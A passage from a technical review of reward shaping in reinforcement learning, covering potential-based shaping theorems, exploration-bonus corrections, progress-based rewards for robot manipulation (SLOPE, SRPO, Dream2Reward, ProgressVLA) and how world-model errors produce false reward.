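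If A in the loop has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 0.5, walking from A to B earns $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = +0.45$, and walking back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The second reward comes one step later, so the discounted sum is $0.45 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0$. The agent gains nothing by repeating the loop, so finishing for a reward of 1 is again the best choice.

Conversely, if an added reward depends only on the transition and leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment, it must take this form, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling all rewards. Other bonuses can leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment, but proving it requires some knowledge of that environment.

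Small changes in the code can break the cancellation. If an engineer leaves $\gamma$ out of the shaping term while the agent still discounts by 0.9, the agent earns $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$ per loop. If all rewards are clipped to between −0.4 and 0.4, it earns $0.4 - 0.36 = 0.04$ per loop.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential computed from a world model changes whenever the model learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. If $\Phi_k$ is the version of the potential at step $k$, the added reward is

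$$F_k = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) - \Phi_k(s_k)$$

The agent subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on arriving, so the sum still telescopes.

The same rule applies when an engineer phases out the shaping with a weight $w_k$. As Bahrpeyma explains in the 2026 review of dynamic reward shaping, the weight has to be part of the potential, so the shaping reward is $\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s_{k+1}) - w_k\Phi(s_k)$. Suppose the weight halves while the agent walks from A to B. The correct rewards are $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ and then $-0.25$, which cancel after discounting. Multiplying each ordinary shaping reward by its current weight instead gives $0.45$ and then $-0.25$, a discounted total of $0.225$. The error at each step is the drop in weight times the potential, so it is negligible if the weight falls by a millionth per step.

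Bahrpeyma points out that if the potential depends on the agent's own networks or replay buffer, the agent's behaviour helps determine later potentials. The theorem then applies to a larger decision problem whose state includes those networks and data. A best policy for that problem may not be best for the original task.

### Replayed transitions

Agents that learn from a replay buffer can easily mix two versions of the potential. Suppose the agent stored both steps of the loop when B's potential was 0.5, and the potential has since risen to 0.8:

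| Potentials used | A to B | B to A | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | +0.45 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both new | +0.72 | −0.8 | 0 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | +0.72 | −0.5 | +0.27 |
| Old on arrival, new on departure | +0.45 | −0.8 | −0.27 |

In the third row, looping forever is worth $0.27/(1-0.81) \approx 1.42$, so the agent again prefers it to finishing. This can happen if the code stores $\Phi(s)$ with each transition but recomputes $\Phi(s')$ when it replays the transition.

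The remedy is to store only the task reward and compute both potentials at replay with the latest version of the potential function. This doesn't reproduce the rewards the agent originally received, but each version gives a valid shaping reward with a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma notes that the agent then faces a sequence of different shaped problems. They all have the same best policies, but the critic has to keep adjusting to new rewards, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does so.

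### The end of an episode or a rollout

An episode that ends after $N$ steps leaves the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ uncancelled, and the policy can influence it by choosing where the episode ends. Suppose a second door at A leads to a dead end, where the episode stops without task reward. If the dead end has a potential of 2, entering it earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, more than finishing the task. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode solves this, since entering the dead end then earns nothing.

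In a Dreamer-style agent, the predicted continuation flag $c_t$ can do this automatically:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat r_t + \gamma c_t\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the model predicts that the episode will end, $c_t$ is close to 0 and the arrival term disappears.

An imagined rollout usually stops before the episode ends, which also leaves a potential term in the return. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and 16 steps, this term is 95% of the final state's potential, so the agent could head for whichever state has the highest potential. Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent which maximises only the next $k$ steps of shaped reward can lose up to $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ of task return over those steps, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the potential's largest absolute value. If $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, the bound is 1.9 for 16 steps and doesn't fall below 0.01 until 1,764 steps.

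A critic can remove the leftover term if it trains on the shaped reward, because its estimate for the final state is then lower by exactly that state's potential. In the earlier three-step rollout, the predicted rewards were 0, 0 and 1, and the imagined return was 1.552. If its four states have potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the shaped rewards are 0.09, 0.17 and 1.6. A critic that has learned the shaped values estimates $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 1, compared with 0.2, 0.5 and 2 for a critic trained on the task reward alone. The λ-return from $s_1$ is again 1.552. With the task-reward critic it would be 2.076, and the extra 0.52 would depend on which states the rollout visited.

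The critic can still be out of date. If the final state's potential has just risen from 0.5 to 0.8, the rollout adds 0.8 while the critic subtracts only 0.5. Until the critic catches up, the actor favors states whose potential has recently increased. This is the same replay mismatch, even though the agent has computed every reward in the rollout correctly. For potentials taken from a critic, Bahrpeyma suggests using a slowly updated copy of the network and updating the potential less often than the critic, but as precautions rather than proven solutions.

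### Novelty bonuses in potential form

The simplest conversion uses the novelty of a state as its potential. The agent usually gets a positive reward for moving to a more novel state and a negative reward for moving back. If it stays in front of a noisy television, it gets $-(1-\gamma)\Phi$ per step, which is never positive. The novelty score should depend only on the state. Ensemble disagreement also depends on the action, so an engineer would have to average it over a fixed set of actions first.

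Forbes and colleagues keep the original bonus until the end of the episode. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), starts from a simple identity. Let $W_t$ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step $t$ onwards. Then $u_t = W_t - \gamma W_{t+1}$, so with $\Phi_t = -W_t$ any bonus is already a difference of potentials. Only the boundary at the end of the episode is wrong. PBIM corrects it by replacing the last bonus with

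$$-\sum_{i=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,i-(N-1)}u_i$$

which takes back every earlier bonus with interest. (The formula in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) has the exponent $i-N$, which would take back about 11% too much at $\gamma = 0.9$.) The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. Forbes and colleagues report that PBIM kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy in two small test environments, and sometimes sped up training.

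After three bonuses of 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the final correction is −0.74. It can be much larger in longer episodes. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and a bonus of 0.01 per step, the correction after 1,000 steps is about −64, and a critic would have to learn to predict it long in advance. A second version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that positive and negative amounts partly cancel before the end.

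*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) generalises the method so that it can subtract bonuses earlier. In Generalized Reward Matching, a schedule sets what fraction of each bonus to subtract at each later step, and the fractions must add up to 1 by the end of the episode. If the method subtracts a bonus of 0.01 ten steps later at $\gamma = 0.997$, the deduction is only 0.0103. However, subtracting a bonus sooner gives it less time to influence the agent, and subtracting it in the same step would cancel it completely.

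An exploration bonus is supposed to make the agent do something it otherwise wouldn't, but if every policy's bonuses add up to the same total, they give a perfect planner no reason to explore. The converted bonus can help only while the agent's value estimates are incomplete, for example because it has learned about a bonus but not yet about the later deduction that cancels it.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* takes another approach, ADOPS, which allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. ADOPS estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, and changes a bonus only when the bonus would favour the wrong action. Suppose the policy's expected task return in a state is 1, and a detour would reduce it to 0.9. If the detour offers a bonus of 0.2 and the expected future bonuses are otherwise equal, ADOPS cuts the 0.2 to just under 0.1, so that the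 detour looks slightly worse than the current policy.

According to Bahrpeyma, ADOPS kept the benefit of an exploration bonus on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the earlier corrections did no better than an agent without a bonus. The size of PBIM's final penalty in long episodes may partly explain the difference. But ADOPS depends on the critic's estimates, so if the critic underestimates the value of a better route that the agent hasn't tried, the correction limits the bonus for trying it.

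### Rewarding accumulated knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back all bonuses at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned remains useful in the next one. They instead define the potential over the agent's whole history $h_t$, which contains every state, action and reward since training began:

$$F_t = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Such a potential can measure the agent's knowledge as well as its position. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and $\phi$ is the number of different levers it has tried. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 levers tried, trying a new lever gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 51 - 50 = -4.1$, while repeating an old one gives −5. Once the agent has tried all 100, every lever gives a shaping reward of −10, so only the task reward distinguishes them.

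They prove two results for this form. The first is about meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm. Adding a history-dependent reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm in every such problem if and only if the reward has the potential form.

The second applies to an ordinary agent that learns a single policy, and it requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the shaping rewards can change how policies rank only through the final potential, $\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N})$. A potential that meets these conditions must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return has a task return within any chosen margin $\epsilon$ of the best. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The proof also assumes episodes of equal length, so if an episode ends early,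 the agent has to receive the remaining shaping rewards at once.

In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues based the shaping potential on the largest distance from the bottom that the car had reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. Rolling back to build up speed doesn't reduce this maximum. Over ten seeds, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping and did not end up avoiding it. An ordinary potential based on the current distance didn't make the agent avoid the goal either, but it didn't help, possibly because the car lost its shaping reward every time it rolled back.

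They also converted a prediction-error bonus. The converted bonus has two parts. One is an ordinary potential, the error of a fixed model on the current state. The other is the best accuracy the agent's dynamics model has achieved so far on a fixed set of test transitions. Watching random images can't raise this accuracy indefinitely. They tested the bonus in a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. With the original bonus at a high enough weight, the agent settled in front of the television. With the converted bonus, it reached the reward faster than an agent without any bonus. This is weak evidence that the converted bonus speeds up learning, because they set the fixed model's errors by hand to be larger further from the start, so the potential already encouraged the agent to move towards the reward.

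With this accuracy potential, a Dreamer agent would earn the same shaping reward for every imagined action, because the world model doesn't learn during an imagined rollout and the model's accuracy stays the same. To use the potential, the agent would have to predict how much a real visit would improve the model. A record such as the car's greatest distance is easier to use, because the agent can update it from the imagined states.

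### A guarantee that turned out to be wrong

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method for turning any advice reward into a shaping reward that they claimed would preserve the best policies. The agent learns a value function for the negated advice and uses it as a potential. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can change which policies are best.

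The potential in this method depends on the action as well as the state, so the term left over after telescoping, $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, depends on the agent's choice of $a_0$. Suppose two actions have task values of 1 and 0.9 and potentials of 0.3 and 0. Their shaped values are 0.7 and 0.9, so the agent prefers the worse action. The identity behind PBIM shows the same problem. Once the agent has fully learned the potential, the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average, so the agent is again training on a plain bonus.

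Subtracting the leftover term would restore the guarantee, but Behboudian and colleagues found that this correction removed much of the method's benefit. Their alternative uses the advice only when choosing actions and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Forbes and colleagues comment that, for part of training, this loses any help the advice could still give. Plan2Explore avoids this trade-off by using a separate task policy.

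Bahrpeyma's review lists disagreement rewards and GoBI's reachability bonus among the methods without any guarantee. Of the 21 entries in its comparison of dynamic shaping methods, six preserve the best policies exactly. None of the six adjusts its signal according to measured task performance, although the theory doesn't rule out doing both. The review covers methods found by following citations rather than by a systematic search, so these numbers may not represent the field.

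### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps its action values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial values, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad. Bahrpeyma cites work that found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance.

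Similarly, in an actor–critic agent like DreamerV3, once the critic has learned the shaped values, the return and the critic's estimate are both lower by $\Phi(s_t)$, so the difference between them, which trains the actor, is the same as without shaping. Any lasting effect comes from the rest of the algorithm. For example, DreamerV3 divides this difference by the spread of returns, which shaping can change because $\Phi$ varies from state to state. This can shift the actor's balance between reward and random behaviour.

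In theory, adding a constant to the potential has no effect on the best policy, but it can matter in practice. If the constant is 1 and $\gamma = 0.997$, every reward falls by 0.003 until the end of the episode, where setting the potential to zero makes up the difference. Bahrpeyma reports that Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved shaping with deep networks.

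When the agent trains in imagined rollouts, the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy applies to the world model, not the real environment. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open and lead to a reward of 1. Shaping changes the imagined return of every policy from the same starting state by the same amount, so a policy that walks to the door keeps its false advantage.

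## Turning predicted progress into reward

Potential-based shaping can use almost any score for states, but it's likely to help only if the score rises as the agent gets closer to success. Task progress, as distinct from learning progress, is an obvious candidate. But researchers use the term for at least three quantities, and each can mislead an agent in a different way.

### Three meanings of progress

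Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf and has just lifted it. One measure of its progress is the expected future return, which a critic estimates. If the robot's policy succeeds from here in 10% of attempts and success gives a reward of 1, the expected return is 0.1, ignoring discounting. After more training, the robot may succeed in 80% of attempts, which would raise the expected return to 0.8 even from the same position.

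Another measure of progress is the distance in latent space from the robot's state, or its whole attempt, to a successful one. This measure doesn't change with the policy as long as the encoder and the successful examples are fixed. But it depends heavily on what the encoder records. LEXA, for example, had trouble with cosine similarity in scenes with objects.

The last is a completion score, a network's estimate of how much of the task is done. Lifting the mug might count as 0.5, no matter who lifted it. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of progress retrospective and expected return prospective. Some progress scorers, including the World Potential Model itself, don't predict dynamics, so they are not world models in the sense used here.

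| Meaning of progress | Depends on the current policy | Depends on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future return | Yes | Only if they are part of the training data |
| Distance to a success | Only if the policy supplies the successful examples or trains the encoder | Yes, if they are the successful examples |
| Completion score | No, once trained | Usually, because they supply the training labels |

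### SLOPE: a potential from an optimistic critic

*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses expected return as the potential. It builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans at every step by sampling action sequences and predicting their returns with a latent world model and a critic. The agent then samples again near the best sequences. In the paper's simulations, it plans only three steps ahead. If every sequence has a predicted return of zero, the planner selects the "best" ones at random and averages noise.

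A critic normally learns the average return. If one attempt in 20 succeeds from a certain state, the average is 0.05. This is correct, but it's so close to the zero of a hopeless state that small errors in the network can hide the difference. Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to underestimates. If $y$ is the training target and $\delta = Q(s,a) - y$ is the critic's error, they multiply the usual loss by

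$$w(\delta) = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } \delta < 0\\ 1-\tau & \text{if } \delta > 0\end{cases}$$

With their setting of $\tau = 0.55$, an underestimate counts 1.22 times as much as an overestimate. In the example, the critic's estimate settles at

$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.05}{0.55 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.95} \approx 0.060$$

instead of 0.05. The effect grows over several uncertain steps, because each estimate becomes part of the target for the step before. If a task has three steps that each succeed with probability 0.2, the true value at the start is 0.008 and the optimistic one is about 0.013, or 60% higher. Li and colleagues describe their estimate as a high-confidence upper bound, but at this setting it is closer to a slightly raised average.

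The potential comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, known as the target network:

$$\Phi(s) = \eta \max_a Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)$$

with $\eta = 1$. The reward predictor and the critic then train on the shaped reward $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead of the sparse one. In a version for DreamerV3, the reward predictor still learns the true task reward, and the shaping is added only to the imagined rewards that train the critic and actor. This version learned faster than ordinary DreamerV3 on both robot-arm tasks they tried.

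### How well SLOPE works

Li and colleagues tested SLOPE on 20 simulated manipulation tasks with five seeds each. With sparse rewards, TD-MPC2 failed on all of them. On the ManiSkill3 tasks, SLOPE reached an average success rate of 92%, compared with 74% for DEMO³ and 55% for MoDem. MoDem adds demonstrations to TD-MPC2, and DEMO³ also receives rewards for hand-defined stages of each task.

SLOPE used demonstrations too, between 5 and 100 for each simulated task. They came from an agent Li and colleagues had trained with dense rewards and full access to the simulator's state, so the results rely indirectly on the kind of reward SLOPE is meant to replace. The demonstrations matter because the potential stays flat until the critic has been trained on a success. SLOPE also learned some sparse tasks without demonstrations, where TD-MPC2 stayed near zero, but it still had to find its first success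 by other means.

Li and colleagues also compared SLOPE with novelty and disagreement bonuses, which they added to MoDem with the same demonstrations. On a pick-and-place task, RND and a disagreement bonus modelled on Plan2Explore both helped a lot, though SLOPE learned faster. On peg insertion, both bonuses did worse than no bonus, probably because they rewarded the robot for finding new ways to miss the hole, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Shaping without the asymmetric loss accounted for much of the improvement on both tasks. The optimism added by that loss further raised the final success rate on peg insertion and sped up learning on pick-and-place.

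On a real robot arm, after about an hour of training with human corrections, SLOPE pushed a cube to its target in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for MoDem. SLOPE grasped a cube in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for MoDem, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Does SLOPE preserve the best policy?

Li and colleagues claim only that each version of the potential, while held fixed, leaves the best policies unchanged. This follows from the shaping theorem, because taking the maximum over actions makes the potential depend only on the state. Bahrpeyma's review did not verify that the theorem's conditions hold for the algorithm as a whole, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

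The potential comes from a critic trained on the shaped reward. In a state where the agent can finish the task for a reward of 1, the critic learns a value of 1 if the potential is 0. If the potential then becomes 1, finishing earns a shaped reward of $1 - 1 = 0$, so the critic learns 0 and the potential returns to 0. Finishing is the best action throughout, but the estimates would alternate forever if the critic fully learned each version of the shaped reward. Updating the target network slowly prevents this, and the potential in this example settles at 0.5, half the true value.

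The learned reward predictor causes another mismatch. Its training targets change with the potential, so it may still predict rewards based on older versions of the potential. The planner adds these predictions to an estimate from a critic that may have adapted sooner, so the potentials no longer cancel exactly. The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode if the agent can choose where the episode ends, but the formula doesn't set it to zero.

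The asymmetric loss is a more basic problem, because it also trains the critic that the planner uses to choose actions. Suppose one action is certain to earn 0.52 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The optimistic critic values the second action at 0.55, so the planner favors it, although its true value is 0.5. More data won't correct this, because the loss raises the value estimate when outcomes are random as well as when they are poorly known. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 removes the bias, but also removes the benefit of optimism.

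### SRPO: distance to successful attempts

A failed attempt can also earn reward for resembling a successful one. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, do this for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their method works on a batch of attempts at a task:

1. V-JEPA 2, a world model pretrained on video, encodes the images from each attempt as a single vector.
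2. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups the successful attempts, so that different ways of doing the task can have different centres.
3. For each failed attempt, the method finds the squared distance $d$ to the nearest centre.
4. It standardises these distances across the failures and converts them to rewards between 0 and 1. Successes earn 1.

Fei and colleagues write the reward for a failure as $\phi((d-\bar d)/\sigma_d)$, where $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the failures' distances. Shorter distances should earn more, so $\phi$ has to be a decreasing function, such as $\phi(x) = 1/(1+e^x)$. In this made-up example, two of six attempts put the mug on the shelf, one holding it by the handle and the other by the rim. Each success is treated as its own cluster centre, and the other four attempts fail:

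| Failed attempt | Distance to "handle" | Distance to "rim" | Nearest | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the mug just before the shelf | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Lifts the mug by the rim, then stalls | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Touches the mug without lifting it | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Moves away from the mug | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0.17 |

The policy update then subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the rewards reflected only success or failure, all four failures would score −0.71. With the distances included, they score 0.24, −0.15, −0.60 and −1.74, and each success scores 1.12, so the agent can learn from the differences between its failures. However, the attempt in which the agent dropped the mug has a positive score, and the update applies that score to every action in the attempt, including the one that caused the drop.

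The rewards are also relative, so adding 100 to every distance in the table would not change them. The best of several very poor attempts therefore still scores well. If the batch contains no successes, there are no centres to measure from.

Fei and colleagues' method raised the average success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 48.9% to 99.2%, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task. Training took between 59 and 219 steps for each of the four task groups. On the longest tasks, success rose from 17.3% to 98.6%. But two other methods, SimpleVLA-RL and RLinf, reached 96.9% and 98.0% by rewarding only success, so progress rewards aren't necessary for a high final score here. Their clearer benefit is faster learning. In Fei and colleagues' own comparison, their method learned faster, especially on long tasks, than GRPO, which uses the same kind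 of update but rewards only success.

The encoder also mattered. When Fei and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose model, success levelled off at around 85%. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies features such as camera position, lighting and layout, their agent improved from 19.4% to 59.6% without training on those variations, and from 30.7% to 82.1% with it. On five real-robot tasks, they report average gains of 66.8% and 86.7% for two policies, but they compare these only with supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the progress reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

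### Dream2Reward: comparing movement with predicted success

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores a movement instead of a state. It trains a model on successful demonstrations to predict the next latent state from an instruction and four recent images. The model doesn't take the robot's action as input, so it predicts what should happen next in a successful attempt, not what the action will cause.

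Every quarter of a second, the method compares the actual change in latent state over the last half-second with the predicted one. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and $m$ the shorter one's length divided by the longer one's. At the published settings, the reward is

$$u_t = a\,m - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

limited to between −1 and 1. The calculation for some typical movements is:

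| Actual change | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| At right angles to the prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost none (1% of the predicted length) | 1 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| Opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The reward is least reliable when the robot should keep still, because the predicted change is then very short and a small error can reverse its direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that prediction errors have a limited effect on the reward, but only when neither change is close to zero.

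Dream2Reward tests its score on 400 real-robot attempts against two other progress scorers, ROBOMETER and Robo-Dopamine. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time with Dream2Reward, 93% with ROBOMETER and 41% with Robo-Dopamine. The test is weaker than it seems because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a robot policy. A scorer that ranked human demonstrations highest and scored everything else at random would get about 93%.

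Training agents on the score is a better test. In simulation, an agent rewarded by Dream2Reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly over five seeds, while one rewarded by Robo-Dopamine learned neither. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest predicted reward on the microwave task, where the true success rate was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

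On four real-robot tasks, each scorer labeled a fixed dataset, and the labels were then used to improve the same policy. Dream2Reward led to 69 successes in 200 trials, ROBOMETER to 56 and Robo-Dopamine to 45, compared with 34 for the original policy. Dream2Reward's lead over the original policy is about four standard errors, but its lead over ROBOMETER is only 1.4.

### ProgressVLA: scoring predicted futures

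ProgressVLA uses the predicted consequences of actions the robot hasn't yet taken. In *Progress-Guided Diffusion Policy for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network on demonstrations to output a completion score. The label for each image is the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, so an image 30 seconds into a 60-second demonstration is labelled 0.5. The network takes the instruction, the first image and the current image as input.

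The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until it has a short sequence of actions. At each of these steps:

1. A world model predicts what the robot will see after the current version of the action sequence.
2. The progress network scores that prediction.
3. The method calculates how a small change in the actions would change the score, by sending gradients back through the progress network and the world model.
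4. It moves the actions slightly in the direction that raises the score.

So far the score only guides the choice of actions, but Yan and colleagues also use it as a reward to fine-tune the policy. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\hat p(s,a)$ is the predicted progress after action sequence $a$, the new policy approximates

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\hat p(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Suppose two sequences are equally likely under the old policy and have predicted progress of 0.6 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 73%. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

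The gains in simulation were small. On CALVIN, where a robot tries to complete five instructions in a row, guidance raised the average number completed from 3.57 to 3.68, and fine-tuning raised it to 3.73. The share of runs that completed all five rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with guidance but fell to 52.0% after fine-tuning. On LIBERO, average success rose from 81.5% to 83.3% with guidance and to 84.5% with the full method.

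On five real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, guidance raised the success rate from 66% to 76% and cut the average number of action sequences from 100.8 to 53.3. The drop in action sequences is more convincing than the gain in success rate, which is about 1.6 standard errors.

The progress network's average error on real demonstrations was 0.10 to 0.12. A robot that finishes a task in 53 action sequences advances by only about 0.02 per sequence, so the network can help only if its errors are similar for the alternatives it compares. Errors in the world model's predicted images add to the uncertainty, as in any method that trains on imagined video.

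### How progress scores fail

In the Dream2Reward experiments, many failed attempts reached a state that resembled a late stage of the task before the robot dropped the object or stalled. Scores from the two progress scorers, Robo-Dopamine and ROBOMETER, often stayed high afterwards. In a separate set of low-rated attempts, Dream2Reward gave below-neutral rewards on 74.5% of steps, compared with 41.3% for ROBOMETER and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine.

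Even a perfect image may not contain enough information to judge progress. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. Picking up the first can look almost the same as picking up the second, so a scorer without memory may give both the same score. The survey recommends that scorers track which parts of the task are complete, which remain and which have been undone.

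A score can also reward movement that achieves nothing. If a demonstrator spends 10 seconds of a 40-second task searching for an object, time-based labels rise by 0.25 even though nothing in the scene has changed. A robot trained on them could earn reward for similar searching movements. Yan and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing demonstrations that advance steadily, but the robot's attempts may not be as steady. Rewarding the level of the score, rather than its increase, is riskier still because the robot can keep collecting reward by waiting just short of the goal. Potential-based shaping removes that incentive, provided the score doesn't keep rising while the robot waits.

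Valid but unfamiliar solutions can score too low. If every demonstration opens the drawer before picking up the spoon, a robot that picks up the spoon first may appear to have made little progress. SRPO reduces this problem by giving the full reward to any attempt that completes the task, and that attempt can become a reference for later failures in the same batch. But an unfinished attempt at a new solution still scores low, which may train the agent to avoid that solution before it ever succeeds with it. SLOPE has less of this problem once the new solution has worked, because its critic learns from returns and doesn't compare the agent's route with a demonstration.

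Finally, an agent may keep credit for progress that it has undone. Suppose lifting a mug raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.8. If the potential stays at 0.8 when the mug falls, the agent keeps the 0.6 reward for lifting it. Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning may make this more likely. In successful attempts, it penalises the progress network whenever its score falls, even if the robot dropped the mug before picking it up again.

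Dream2Reward usually detects the drop, but its rewards for picking up the mug and dropping it don't necessarily cancel out. If picking up the mug takes five scored movements at 0.8 each and dropping it takes one at −1, the robot gains 3 every time it repeats the cycle. Subtracting the average reward before training, as Zhang and colleagues do, may reduce this gain but won't necessarily eliminate it.

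## How model errors enter the reward

Even a perfect progress score or task-reward predictor gives false reward if the world model predicts a future that can't happen. During imagined rollouts, an agent receives whatever reward its networks compute, so the policy can learn to pursue reward caused by an error in any of them.

### From wrong prediction to false reward

Suppose a robot's gripper closes just beside a mug, and the world model predicts that the mug rises with the gripper. A reward predictor that correctly rewards lifted mugs will then reward a failed grasp. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned simulator, calls this kind of systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes "hallucination".

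*DreamTrue* (2026) gives an idea of how often world models predict success for actions that fail. The researchers used a world model to generate videos of 240 action sequences from four robot policies on three two-handed tasks. People judged whether each video showed a success, so errors in a learned reward predictor played no part. The baseline model often showed a completed task where the grasp had failed in the simulator. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. The baseline's success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. The test did not select for actions that the model gets wrong, so a policy that trains on the model's predictions may run into larger errors.

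The reward predictor can also misjudge a state that the world model has predicted correctly. A predictor trained on 20 successes, all with the gripper above a shelf, may reward the robot for raising an empty gripper to the same place. The risk is greater when an imagined rollout reaches a latent state unlike any in the replay buffer, because no training data constrain the predictor's output there. *VLAW* (2026), which uses a learned reward model to pick out successful imagined rollouts, reports that a threshold on the scores removed many false successes.

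*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in imagined videos with errors in the reward model that uses them. For each of 384 simulated starting states, the reward model had to choose the best of five movements lasting at most 0.4 seconds. It chose correctly 30.0% of the time when given only the first image, the instruction and the actions. Adding an imagined video of the outcome raised this to 33.1%, and adding a recorded video instead raised it to 50.5%. The imagined videos therefore lacked most of the useful information in the recordings, even over such a short time. The reward model also made many errors of its own, since it still chose wrongly about half the time with recorded videos.

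A critic can spread a false reward to states far from where it arose. Suppose the reward predictor wrongly gives 1 for a single imagined state, and the agent uses 16-step rollouts with $\gamma = 0.997$. At first, only rollouts that reach the state include the false reward. Once the critic has learned it, rollouts that end nearby include the critic's inflated estimate, and each round of updates spreads the error to earlier states. A hundred steps before the false reward, it still adds $0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$ to the estimated value. The agent may then prefer one corridor to another even though the model predicts every step in both correctly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner uses predictions to choose the next action, while learning in imagination carries prediction errors into the policy and the critic. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded trajectories, which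 can reduce a false value if the recordings cover the affected states.

An uncertainty estimate may miss any of these errors. If every ensemble member wrongly predicts that the mug will rise, an uncertainty penalty does not remove the false reward. Uncertainty can also be too high, as when a prediction-error bonus keeps an agent in front of a noisy television. Even a bonus based on accurate uncertainty estimates can make the problem worse, because it draws the policy towards states where the predicted task reward is least reliable.

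Errors in the encoder are harder to correct with more data. Suppose a door opens only with a key, opening it earns a reward of 1, and the agent held the key in 80% of its recorded attempts to open it. If the key covers only four pixels of a 64 × 64 image, an encoder trained to reconstruct images may leave it out. The world model then predicts that the door opens with probability 0.8, whether or not the agent has the key. Fetching the key takes time and adds nothing to the imagined return, so the actor learns to go straight to the door, which stays shut in the real environment. As these failures accumulate in the replay buffer, the predicted probability falls for all attempts, including those with the key. The agent may then stop trying the door.

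### Why the errors don't average out

Averaging many imagined rollouts reduces random errors in a policy's estimated return. But training moves towards the policies with the highest estimates, so it favours those whose returns are overestimated.

Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true return of 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is typically about 8.2. With only ten policies it would be about 6.5, so searching over more policies makes the overestimate worse.

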